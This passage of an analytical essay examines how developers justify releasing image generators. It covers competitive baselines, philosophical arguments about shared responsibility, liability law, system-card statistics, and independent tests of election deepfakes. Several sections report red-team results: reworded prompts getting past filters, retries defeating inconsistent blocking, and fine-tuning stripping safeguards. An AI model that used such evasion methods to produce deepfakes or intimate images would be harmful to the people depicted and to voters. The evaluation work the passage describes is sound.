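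A developer's release may also put competitive pressure on rivals to bring theirs forward. If so, holding back reduces that pressure. In the table, cutting the chance of a rival release from 80% to 40% doubles the added harm from 12 months to 24. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if companies count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Their predictions then come true, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the releases were inevitable.

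Some companies have written this reasoning into policy. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, not image abuse. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

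That last promise does restrain the company making it, but it still ties one company's standard to another's. Williams and colleagues worry that the least responsible developer will set the baseline for everyone, and that one defector could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at once. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

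Kamachee and colleagues reject the corresponding argument about intimate images, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply, in part, that obstacles deter casual abusers even when determined ones get round them, and that early releases shape later ones. LAION-5B, a large collection of web pictures, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many generators on the original, including Stable Diffusion models that people still use. A more careful first release might have given later developers better materials, so it may matter who releases first.

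### Who is responsible when nobody makes a difference

If two developers finish equivalent open-weight generators on the same day, and each will publish whatever the other does, then each faces a 100% chance of a rival release with no delay, so each developer's added harm is zero. Both calculations are correct, but together they account for none of the 36 months of harm that would have been avoided if both developers had held back.

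The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of case in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He distinguished two excuses that people tend to treat as one: that my contribution is too small to matter, and that someone else will do it if I don't.

Glover answered the first argument with a story about a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the bandits on these grounds. He proposed that when a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

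Glover's principle fits one harm of image generators well, the loss of trust in genuine photographs. Mostaque told Olson that people would learn to shrug off fake pictures as "probably just created", and she took this to mean that they would trust the internet even less. If each new generator makes people slightly less willing to believe a genuine photograph, the loss is real even though no single release may have a noticeable effect. The principle isn't needed to explain the harm of intimate images, because the extra victims in a 5% increase are particular people who each suffer the whole harm, even if nobody can tell which victims the latest release affected.

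Glover was more sympathetic to the second excuse. As a consequentialist, he judged acts by their outcomes, and by that standard the excuse can be perfectly good. If the same people will suffer whatever a developer does, withholding the generator protects nobody and loses its benefits. Someone who still refuses to release it seems to care more about staying blameless than about the victims. But Glover cautioned that the excuse is true less often than people suppose, because what one person does affects what others do and what that person does next. The arithmetic in the two sections above also suggests this.

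Other philosophers reject the excuse even where it is true. In 1973, Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. A consequentialist will probably tell him to accept. Williams didn't insist that this was wrong, but he thought the reasoning left out something important: George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's. An engineer might refuse to work on an unfiltered generator for the same reason, even without expecting the refusal to prevent any abuse.

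Derek Parfit tried to answer this excuse while still judging acts by their effects. In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes his death any more certain. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

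A variation of the case is closer to generators released one after another. One man poisons a victim, who will soon die in pain. A second man then saves someone else's life in the only way he can, which also kills the victim immediately and painlessly. He would not have done this if the victim had not been poisoned. Parfit held that the second man acts rightly and that the poisoner alone is responsible for the harm.

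For a developer, much then depends on what it would have done if nobody had released a comparable generator first. If a company publishes a useful generator only because equivalent ones are already public, it resembles the second man. If it would have published anyway, it resembles one of the two shooters, and it is mostly luck that earlier generators existed. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, but a company that argued for release before any comparable open model existed has given them some evidence that it would have published anyway.

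Consequentialists can reply to Parfit that the last developer to release controls only its own decision, and that belonging to a guilty group doesn't show it could have spared anyone. Frank Jackson argued in "Group Morality" (1987) that a group can act wrongly while each member acts rightly. If everyone on a road drives too fast, a lone driver who slows down may cause a crash, so each driver is right to keep up, even though they would all be safer if everyone slowed down.

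Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), defended consequentialism differently. If a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25, most purchases change nothing, but 1 in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should expect to add one chicken. A developer who doesn't know whether a rival will follow is in much the same position, and the 12 months in the example are an expected harm of the same kind.

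Kagan's reply is the better guide when developers can't be sure that rivals will release comparable generators, and Jackson's is better when they can. In the second case, appealing to an individual developer's conscience may achieve little, and the rule that all developers follow needs to change.

### Safeguards whatever rivals do

Courts have already faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops a fatal cancer after a career at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but in some jurisdictions courts would hold all of them liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could face similar liability when several models contribute to one harm, such as a non-consensual intimate image,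 though they don't offer a full legal analysis.

The comparison isn't exact, because the mining companies exposed the worker themselves, whereas a developer supplies a tool that somebody else chooses to misuse. A legislature can deal with that by treating a lack of safeguards as the developer's own fault, as Arkansas did in Act 827, enacted in April 2025. The passage that Kamachee and colleagues quote allows the state's Attorney General to sue a provider or developer of image generation technology used to make a deepfake if the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The clause does not require proof that no other generator could have made the picture.

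A rule like this avoids the main weakness of a fixed limit on total harm, because it doesn't forbid the sixth developer's release. It still burdens developers, though, and may achieve little at first if abusers keep using older generators. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, burden small developers and academics more than large companies.

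A developer could argue that its safeguards were "reasonable" because they matched everyone else's, which would again judge each release against a moving baseline. American courts have long been wary of that defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court following him would ask whether the developer of an open-weight generator could have filtered sexual material out of the training data, not only whether its rivals had.

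Legislators can also ban a kind of tool. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to make it an offence to create or supply AI tools that undress people in photographs. Under such a ban, a developer could not defend itself by pointing to similar tools, since supplying any of them would be an offence. General-purpose generators are harder to cover this way, because their developers did not build them to undress people, even though users can make them do it.

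## What developers say when they release or withhold an image generator

In formal documents, developers seldom write that a new image generator adds no risk. Since 2021, OpenAI has written that at least five of its models could each do new damage without restrictions, and that it therefore restricted them. The claim that a release changes nothing appears more often in interviews, such as Emad Mostaque's about Stable Diffusion, and in research papers, where most researchers answer a conference form's question about misuse in a sentence or two. Supporting either claim requires a comparison with existing generators, and very few developers have published one.

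### A filtered model, tested against public ones

*GLIDE* (2021), an OpenAI paper, makes one of the earliest comparisons. It describes a generator that let unskilled users make convincing edits to photographs, and warns that releasing it without safeguards would "significantly reduce the skills required to create convincing disinformation or Deepfakes". The implied comparison is with the photo-editing software people had at the time.

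OpenAI withheld the full 3.5-billion-parameter model and released a 300-million-parameter version trained on filtered pictures. To build the main filter, the researchers labelled several thousand pictures according to whether they showed people, trained a classifier on the labels, and tuned it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people in them. It missed none in a fresh batch of 1,024 pictures. The researchers also filtered out violent pictures and two hate symbols. They then attacked the finished model with adversarial prompts to see what people with access to the weights could do with it, and it never produced a recognisable human.

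After testing their own safeguards, the researchers tried combining the filtered model with software that was already public, because "no model lives in a vacuum". They used a free program that steers an image model with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP had been trained on unfiltered data, and with its help the filtered model could make some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery. But pairing CLIP with an image model that anyone could already download produced pictures of roughly the same quality, and often more recognisable ones. The researchers also tested a new version of CLIP that they planned to release. On the prompts they tried, it was not significantly better than the existing public versions at producing violent pictures or pictures of people.

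That was a real test of marginal risk, done two years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their six steps, but it was small and informal, and the researchers described what they saw without giving counts or ratings. They did not report fine-tuning the filtered model on pictures of people, which might have restored some of what the filter removed. The model could still fill in an erased part of a real photograph, and they left the misuse of that feature for further research.

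The released model was less capable because it was smaller and trained on filtered data. Raters favored the full model over a small one trained on unfiltered data by about 105 Elo points for photorealism, which means the full model would win about 65% of the time. Filtering reduced quality further, and the released model drew even a recycling symbol less faithfully, probably because it was trained on fewer images.

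### More risk than a model nobody had

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 followed GLIDE in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) says the model's improvements "also raise the risk profile over GLIDE" because, as the technology matures, pictures carry fewer signs that an AI made them.

Their own measurements give this reason little support. When raters were asked which of two pictures looked more photorealistic, they chose DALL-E 2's over GLIDE's 48.9% of the time, give or take 3.1 points, which is a tie. DALL-E 2's clear advantage was variety, with raters finding its sets of pictures more diverse 70.5% of the time. Variety gives an abuser more pictures to choose from, but it doesn't make any one of them harder to recognise as a fake. The researchers could still have been right that the risk had risen, but the reason would be wider access, since far more people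 would use DALL-E 2.

The baseline was also odd, because the GLIDE in these tests was the full model, which the public never had. People outside OpenAI had only the filtered version, which couldn't draw people. The gap between that version and DALL-E 2 was much larger than the paper's comparison suggests. Developers naturally compare a new model with their previous one, because they have both, but that comparison may reveal little about what an abuser could already use.

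The researchers did say that a model's risk depends on its training data, its guardrails and who gets access, and they referred readers to a separate risk document by Mishkin and colleagues. According to a passage from that document, quoted in an AI Incident Database article, even if the preview of DALL-E 2 did no harm itself, showing what it could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". OpenAI had therefore foreseen, in general terms, that a release with guardrails could help inspire one without them, as DALL-E 2 did with Stable Diffusion.

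### Google withholds two models

Google researchers introduced the image generators Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June. In the Imagen paper, Saharia and colleagues reported that raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's, and said that they would not release the code or a public demonstration. The Parti team also decided not to release its model, code or data without further safeguards. Both teams were worried about misuse and about the pornography and demeaning stereotypes in training data from the web.

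These were reasons for caution, but neither Google's decision to withhold Imagen nor Stability AI's decision to release Stable Diffusion was based on a measurement of how much misuse a release would add. Google could correct a mistake by changing its mind, and it later offered Imagen's successors as hosted models, but nobody could withdraw Stable Diffusion once it was released.

At the time, Google also couldn't have justified an open release by pointing to comparable open models, because none existed, though one did by the end of August.

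### Stability AI puts the user in charge

In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, its August 2022 announcement, Stability AI says it has been working hard on a safe and ethical release, and it points to a licence and a filter. The announcement does not compare the model with any other generator.

The model's licence, Rombach, Esser and contributors' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), acknowledges concerns about misuse in its opening lines. It makes ethical and legal use of the model "your responsibility" and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. Such terms may deter companies with lawyers, but not anonymous individuals running the model on their own graphics cards.

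The filter was on by default, and the announcement says its settings can be "readily adjusted" by users. Its stated purpose was to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", so it protected users from pictures they hadn't asked for. Somebody who wants an abusive picture of a classmate does desire the output and can change the settings, so the filter doesn't protect the classmate.

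OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* also warns that a model trained on violent and sexual pictures might produce them even for innocuous prompts. OpenAI's filtering of the training data helped against such pictures whether or not users asked for them, whereas Stability AI aimed its filter only at those users hadn't asked for.

### Risks that are new to OpenAI's customers

OpenAI kept adding safeguards to its hosted models. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that check prompts. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks and safeguards.) In March 2025 the company built an image generator into its language model GPT-4o. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI used the technical term when it promised to describe "the marginal risks we've focused on". It said three new abilities could create risks "in ways that previous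 models could not": transforming an uploaded picture, photorealism, and following detailed instructions.

The previous models that OpenAI's addendum refers to are generative models like the company's own DALL-E series. By 2025, people could already make photorealistic pictures of a particular person with open-weight models. The risks were new for OpenAI's customers, many of whom would never have installed such a model, but much less new for a determined abuser. The harm added by the release depends on both groups, and the addendum covers only the customers.

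OpenAI compared GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 on bias. When a prompt described one person without giving a sex, GPT-4o drew a man 79% of the time and DALL-E 3 86%. The results for erotic content cover only GPT-4o. With every safeguard on, it stayed within policy in 97.9% of 364 tests based on the work of human attackers and in 99.2% of 927 automated tests. These results measure how well the safeguards work, but they can't show whether an abuser gained anything from the switch to GPT-4o.

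OpenAI loosened its rule on public figures with GPT-4o. Safeguards on the DALL-E models were meant to block every picture of a public figure. GPT-4o would draw adult public figures who had not opted out, within the limits that applied to photographs of anyone else. OpenAI gave satire, education and political speech as reasons. A release that loosens a rule like this can add to misuse even if the pictures are no better.

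### One per cent of what?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) says that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could "allow more convincing deepfakes" than its two predecessors. It then reports tests of the safeguards. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, generated the pictures, had an AI grader judge each one ten times, and counted how many of the forbidden ones its filters would have caught.

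| Images 2.0 | Pictures generated | Broke the rules | Filters caught | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 658 (96.1% of those) | 27 (0.9% of all) |
| Thinking mode | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 406 (87.5% of those) | 58 (0.8% of all) |

The model is about as safe overall with thinking mode, in which it reasons before it draws, as without it. The filters catch a smaller share of bad requests in thinking mode because the model turns more of them into harmless pictures. A developer could truthfully quote either column, but only the last one measures how often an attacker succeeds.

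In the same document, OpenAI looked for uplift in one area by asking a bioweapons expert whether diagrams from the model could help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert thought that in limited cases they might. OpenAI reported no equivalent test for deepfakes, such as whether Images 2.0 fools more viewers than Images 1.5 does. Such a test would have been much easier to run, since testers could have used harmless pictures of people who had agreed to take part.

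OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, repeats the warning about more convincing deepfakes, this time compared with Images 2.0. It also adds a test of both systems on the same hostile prompts. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.64% of the prompts with Images 2.0, and for 1.09% and 1.41% with the two versions of Images 2.5. For sexual content, the figures were 2.07%, 0.52% and 1.04%.

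This is a better design than testing the new system alone, but the numbers are very small. The sexual-content percentages match four, one and two failures in 193 prompts. OpenAI compared the systems using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where one system failed and the other didn't, to see whether one system had more of those failures than chance would explain. None of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant.

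With failures this rare, the test also couldn't have detected a moderate deterioration, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no difference. If a new system fails on everything the old one failed on, plus five more prompts, the result is as lopsided as five coin tosses all landing the same way. The chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Six extra failures would meet it, at about 3%. The failure rate could therefore double, from four of the 193 prompts to eight, without producing a significant result.

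The change from one card to the next also doesn't establish a trend. Images 2.0 let through about 0.9% in April's test and 1.64% in September's, but OpenAI may have used harder prompts or a stricter grader the second time. The company stresses that neither figure estimates how often ordinary users get an unsafe picture.

Even a reliable fall in the failure rate wouldn't show that harm fell. Going from 1.64% to 1.09% cuts the rate by a third. But if people made 50% more attempts because the new model was better or more famous, as many unsafe pictures would get through as before, and each might be more convincing. OpenAI keeps the logs, so it can count the attempts. Without the logs, outsiders can check only one factor in the formula for added harm.

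OpenAI's two cards from 2026 also leave out open-weight generators. Running the same prompts through the best of these would probably make OpenAI's safeguards look good. It would also help show whether abusers could already use other generators for the requests that OpenAI's filters miss.

### Developers who publish the weights

A developer of open weights has more reason to make that comparison, because it will have no filters or logs to rely on after release. Black Forest Labs describes such a comparison in its model card for FLUX.2 [dev]. Outside testers tried to get CSAM and NCII from the model, using text and uploaded pictures, and compared it with other open-weight models. The company says that FLUX.2 resisted these attempts better than the leading open-weight models, and that it approved the release based on these findings.

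This is the right baseline for the decision, but it compares models as their developers released them, and abusers often work with altered ones. If fine-tuning removes FLUX.2's resistance as easily as that of its rivals, then after a few weeks the models will be equally unprotected, and one of them will make better pictures. The comparison would therefore need a second round, in which testers alter each model with the same modest effort and repeat the tests.

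Most open-weight developers have published far less. Kamachee and colleagues found that ten developers of open-weight video generators had reported little or nothing about preventing NCII. That finding may not apply to image generators, and a developer may have filtered its data without mentioning it. But a regulator or hosting site can't give credit for precautions that nobody has described, and a developer that has measured nothing has no basis for saying that its release makes no difference.

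### What a conference asks

Researchers make the claim most explicitly in papers on techniques that improve someone else's generator. Many submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which requires a checklist at the end of each paper. They answer each question yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification.

Two of the questions bear on misuse. One is whether the paper discusses its positive and negative effects on society. The guidelines for that question distinguish between harms by how directly the research could lead to them. Under these guidelines, it is legitimate to point out that better image quality could help people make deepfakes for disinformation, but researchers needn't point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could let people train deepfake generators faster.

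The other question, which uses image generators as an example, is whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. According to the guidelines, effective safeguards are hard to provide, but researchers should make a good-faith effort.

The distinction between improving image quality and developing generic algorithms makes sense in extreme cases. An optimiser that speeds up the training of every neural network has no particular connection to fake photographs, and a paragraph about deepfakes in each such paper would inform nobody. The distinction is harder to apply to methods that work only on image generators and make them faster or cheaper to run without improving quality. A researcher could treat these methods as generic, but cost and slow generation are much of what stops a casual abuser from making an abusive picture.

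Neither question asks researchers to compare their method's risk with that of existing models. Researchers who write that their method adds no risk beyond those models choose to make that comparison, and the form doesn't require evidence for it.

### "The generation remains the same"

The simplest defence is that the new method produces the same pictures as the old model. In *Is One GPU Enough?*, Tragakis, Aversa and colleagues (2024) present Pixelsmith, which enlarges pictures from Stable Diffusion XL in patches, adding detail as it goes. On a single graphics card, it can turn an image 1,024 pixels square into one 32,768 pixels square, with about a thousand times as many pixels. They answered no to the question about effects on society because "the generation remains the same as the pre-trained model".

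This can't be literally true. The paper is about pictures that the original model could not make, with finer detail and fewer flaws. In one example, the method corrects the disfigured hands of a bust. By the conference's own distinction, this is an improvement in quality.

Tragakis and colleagues may still be right in their conclusion. A person who wants to humiliate somebody has little use for a picture with a billion pixels, and Stable Diffusion XL could already make ordinary-sized pictures on a single graphics card. This is a better argument than the one they gave.

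The defence holds in general only if the pictures match those from existing tools in ways that matter to a victim or a viewer, such as how recognisable the person is and how often people mistake the picture for a photograph. The effort has to match as well, since comparing only the pictures would not show if a new method made identical ones ten times faster.

### "Their safeguards"

*Diff-Aid* (2026) presents an add-on that makes an image generator follow its prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the add-on strengthens or weakens the influence of individual words. It adds 1.5% to the size of FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.08 seconds to the time a picture takes, and training it took about six hours on eight high-end chips. The paper answers yes to a question about safeguards. It says that it uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 "and their safeguards", and that its own model "will not bring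 more risk than SD3.5 or Flux.1".

In the conclusion of the same paper, they wrote that people could misuse their work to make realistic fakes, "increasing risks of misinformation and deepfakes". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the second is only about image generators in general.

Their experiments don't settle the question. Volunteers compared pictures from FLUX.1 with and without the add-on. Of 3,200 votes, 44.5% favored the version with the add-on, 15.8% favored the plain one, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the add-on won 74% of the time. Pictures that are better overall could also be more convincing fakes, but the volunteers judged which picture was better, not whether either would pass for a real photograph.

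Whether a model's safeguards carry over to an add-on like Diff-Aid depends on where they are implemented. If a developer removed sexual pictures from the model's training data, the effect remains, because Diff-Aid doesn't change the model's weights. An add-on could still bring back some of the missing material through its own training data, so the researchers would have to check those pictures too (Diff-Aid was trained on about 77,000). A filter that examines finished pictures is a separate program, so it carries over only if the new software still runs it. Licence terms still apply formally, though not necessarily in practice.

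Diff-Aid, an add-on for image generators, works with LoRA files that other people have made, and its developers report richer detail and more vivid textures when they combine the two. They tested the combination on art styles, but nothing in the design suggests that it would help only with those. If somebody has already made a variant for abuse, an add-on like this might improve that variant's pictures too.

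Tragakis and colleagues used a weaker form of this defence. They answered no to the question about safeguards and explained that they had used a pre-trained model "without altering the weights". That explains who trained the model, but a method can make a model more useful to an abuser without changing its weights.

Researchers could test the defence fairly cheaply by running the same forbidden requests through the generator with and without the add-on, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5. They would need enough prompts to detect any difference that matters. For the most sensitive material, a specialist organisation would have to run the test, because making such pictures is illegal in many places even for testing.

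### "Comparable models exist"

A developer who says a release adds no more risk than FLUX.1 is also saying that FLUX.1 is already available. This justifies the release only if FLUX.1 is as easy to find and abuse as the new model, as well as being as good at making images.

*GLIDE* showed how to start measuring what a release adds to misuse, by swapping the new component into public software and checking whether anything got worse. Few developers have done anything similar since. Independent testers have compared several generators on the same harmful requests, which gives some idea of what developers would find. Records of downloads and variants show which models people treat as substitutes in practice.

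### "The benefits outweigh the harm"

Finally, a developer can defend a release without denying that it adds harm. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* argues that open models let researchers and the authorities "look under the hood" to evaluate how a model works. It adds that the licence for the company's most capable models forbids unlawful or exploitative use.

Developers can have a good reason to release a model if its benefits outweigh the harm, and saying so is more candid than saying that nothing will change. But this argument requires an estimate of the harm to compare with the benefit, so it still depends on the measurement that the other defences lack. The benefit also has to be marginal, meaning something people gain from this release that they couldn't get from existing models or from a more restricted release of the same one.

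Inspection is a weak example by that standard, because Stability AI had already given Stable Diffusion to researchers before it published the weights for everyone in August 2022, so some outsiders could already inspect it. The public release let artists, hobbyists and small companies run the model without paying for each picture or asking permission. Those benefits were large, and they are the ones to weigh against the abuse. But the added benefit shrinks with each comparable release, for the same reason that the added harm does. An artist with nineteen free generators gains little from a twentieth. A developer who argues that its model is too similar to others to add any harm will therefore find it hard to argue that the model adds much good.

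## Controlled tests of deceptive and inappropriate image generation

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked popular AI tools to make false evidence of election fraud. Every tool did so at least some of the time. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes some of the results, including a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

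The researchers used a list of 100 requests that would work in any tool. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that most chatbots had refused to write such a list, but xAI's chatbot Grok agreed. He said each tool then made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, many of them very convincing. That description could fit a tool that made 10 of the 100 or one that made 90, so comparing the models would require a rate for each.

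In October, Ahmed and Doyle reran the test on six image generators and found real improvement only at OpenAI (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). The table combines Ahmed's account with EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons, or refused |
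| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Changed little |

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company now uses a cartoon style when people request pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting.

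Another test from the same month was by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator made false pictures of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both this result and the previous one can be right, though they seem to conflict, because OpenAI's cartoon rule is about voting and NewsGuard asked for pictures of candidates. A tool can look much safer or much worse depending on which of these two subjects a tester chooses.

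The Brennan Center's main finding gives some support to a developer who says that a new release changes little. If all six tools already make convincing fakes, a seventh that does the same adds less than it would if the other six refused. Similarly, OpenAI's improvement may prevent few fakes if people who get a cartoon from ChatGPT try another app. The test can't show how many people switch apps, because the researchers sent every request themselves.

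It did find one case in which two tools together did more than one alone. Runway drew a scene but left out the incriminating detail, and Gemini added the missing detail when the researchers gave it the picture. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues, who thought a second model might give an abuser something the first did not.

### Unwilling or unable

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, ran an earlier test of this kind before the 2024 US election. Its researchers gave each of four tools 40 requests, half for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations and half for pictures suggesting election fraud or voter intimidation. They tried a plain request first and then reworded it. A tool failed if either version produced a picture that at least two of three researchers found realistic and potentially misleading. The counts below are calculated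 from the group's percentages.

| Tool, March 2024 | Voting pictures (of 20) | Candidate pictures (of 20) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 15 | 0 | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 8 | 6 | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 11 | 0 | 28% |
| All four | 47 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 41% |

DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt, but it seems about as safe as Image Creator because many of its pictures had errors that made them unrealistic. A model with the same lax rules and more realistic pictures would have failed far more often, so a developer could double its model's failure rate just by improving image quality. Testers who want to know what a new model adds need to record refusals and poor pictures separately.

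ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator both used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so the difference in their scores comes from the services built around the model or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility because each tool received only 40 requests, which gives each overall rate a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Midjourney did clearly worse than ChatGPT Plus, but the ranking of the other three tools is unreliable.

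OpenAI's results also reversed between 2024 and 2026. In March 2024, ChatGPT Plus made none of the requested pictures of candidates but more than half of those about voting. By October 2026, it was answering requests about voting fraud with cartoons, while NewsGuard was getting false pictures of candidates 80% of the time. The testers used different requests and scoring, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the reversal fits OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to drop its general block on public figures.

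The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the rules on public figures more directly by asking six image and video generators to show each of fifteen well-known people at the scene of a protest, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Grok accepted all fifteen requests, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed a real person only if that person had opted in, although a detection company made deepfakes with it within a day of its release. Gemini had been among the strictest tools, but a new version that October produced realistic images of Biden, Trump, Swift and others.

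The Tow Center's test measures whether image generators accept requests more than whether the images cause harm, since a picture of a politician at a protest may be satire. It also shows that a generator can accept a request without producing a convincing fake. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests for images of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither produced a good likeness. A count of accepted requests would wrongly class both as able to fake him, though the results might have been very different if a tester had uploaded a photograph.

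### The same requests for eighteen weeks

Most of these tests cover a single point in time. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) instead sent the same 400 requests to each of three services every week from August to November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests per service. They took 200 headlines about eight politicians from reliable and unreliable news sites, and had a language model turn each one into two differently worded requests for a photograph.

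| Service | Model | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DALL-E 3 | 17.0% |
| Stability AI | Stable Image Core | 14.8% |
| StarryAI | A fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL | 0% |

OpenAI and Stability AI behaved very differently, although they look similar here. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until about two weeks before the election. It then suddenly began blocking roughly 64% of the requests, including 96% of those for people on the two presidential tickets, and continued until two weeks after the election. Someone testing the service in mid-October would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from someone testing it a week later, though both would have been correct at the time.

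OpenAI blocked between 15% and 20% of requests in most weeks, and it rewrote the ones it accepted. Every original request named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting. OpenAI's 83% acceptance rate alone would therefore make it look much laxer than it was, because the accepted requests would have produced very few pictures of the politicians named.

OpenAI also blocked requests inconsistently. When it blocked one wording of a request, it blocked the other only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI. A persistent user can get around inconsistent blocking with little more than another attempt, though OpenAI's rewriting would usually still have removed the name.

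StarryAI is the most relevant to what another release adds, because it ran an open-weight model as a hosted service and accepted every prompt. In 2024, people who knew nothing about graphics cards could already use it to get pictures of named politicians from a variant of Stable Diffusion XL. Greene and colleagues didn't rate how realistic the pictures were, so a newer generator might make more realistic ones. But if a new release was equally permissive, and no more realistic or better known, its developer would have had a fairly good case that it added little to this kind of misuse.

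Greene and colleagues left out open-weight models that people run themselves, reasoning that most misleading political content on social media comes from ordinary users, who usually lack the skill or hardware to run them. They add that even Russia and Iran have used OpenAI's tools in influence operations. If they are right about ordinary users, a new app is best compared with other easy-to-use services, because a powerful model that few people can install is a weak substitute for the app.

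OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the major-party candidates for president and vice president in the month before the 2024 election. The number suggests considerable demand, though many of the requests may have been jokes. How much the refusals achieved depends on what people did next, and OpenAI's logs don't show whether they used other companies' tools instead.

### What only the new tool would make

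A test comes closer to measuring marginal risk if it shows which requests a new tool accepts that older tools refuse. In *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster and Rubinson (2024) ran such a test for NewsGuard within a week of the August 2024 launch of Grok's image generator. They asked Grok, Midjourney and DALL-E 3 to illustrate each of 20 false stories from NewsGuard's database.

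| Which tools made the picture | Requests |
|---|---|
| All three | 2 |
| Grok and Midjourney | 7 |
| Grok only | 7 |
| None | 4 |

Grok made 16 of the 20 requested pictures (80%), Midjourney made 9 and DALL-E 3 made 2. Midjourney could already make 9 of Grok's 16, so Grok added 7 that neither of the other tools made, or 35% of the requests. With only 20 requests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

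Even the seven images that only Grok produced were new only in comparison with two fairly strict tools. Grok first generated images with FLUX.1, and anyone with a good graphics card could already download a version of that model. StarryAI also accepted every request that Greene and colleagues sent it that month. If Brewster and Rubinson had included FLUX.1 and StarryAI in their comparison, they might have found no images that only Grok would produce.

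That would support the claim that another release doesn't lead to worse images, but it would leave open whether more people misuse image generators as a result. Grok made the model available to all its users on X, in the same app where they could post the images. None of these tests measures the effect of that wider access, because every tester already knew where to find each tool and had a reason to try it.

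### Violent, hateful and sexual pictures

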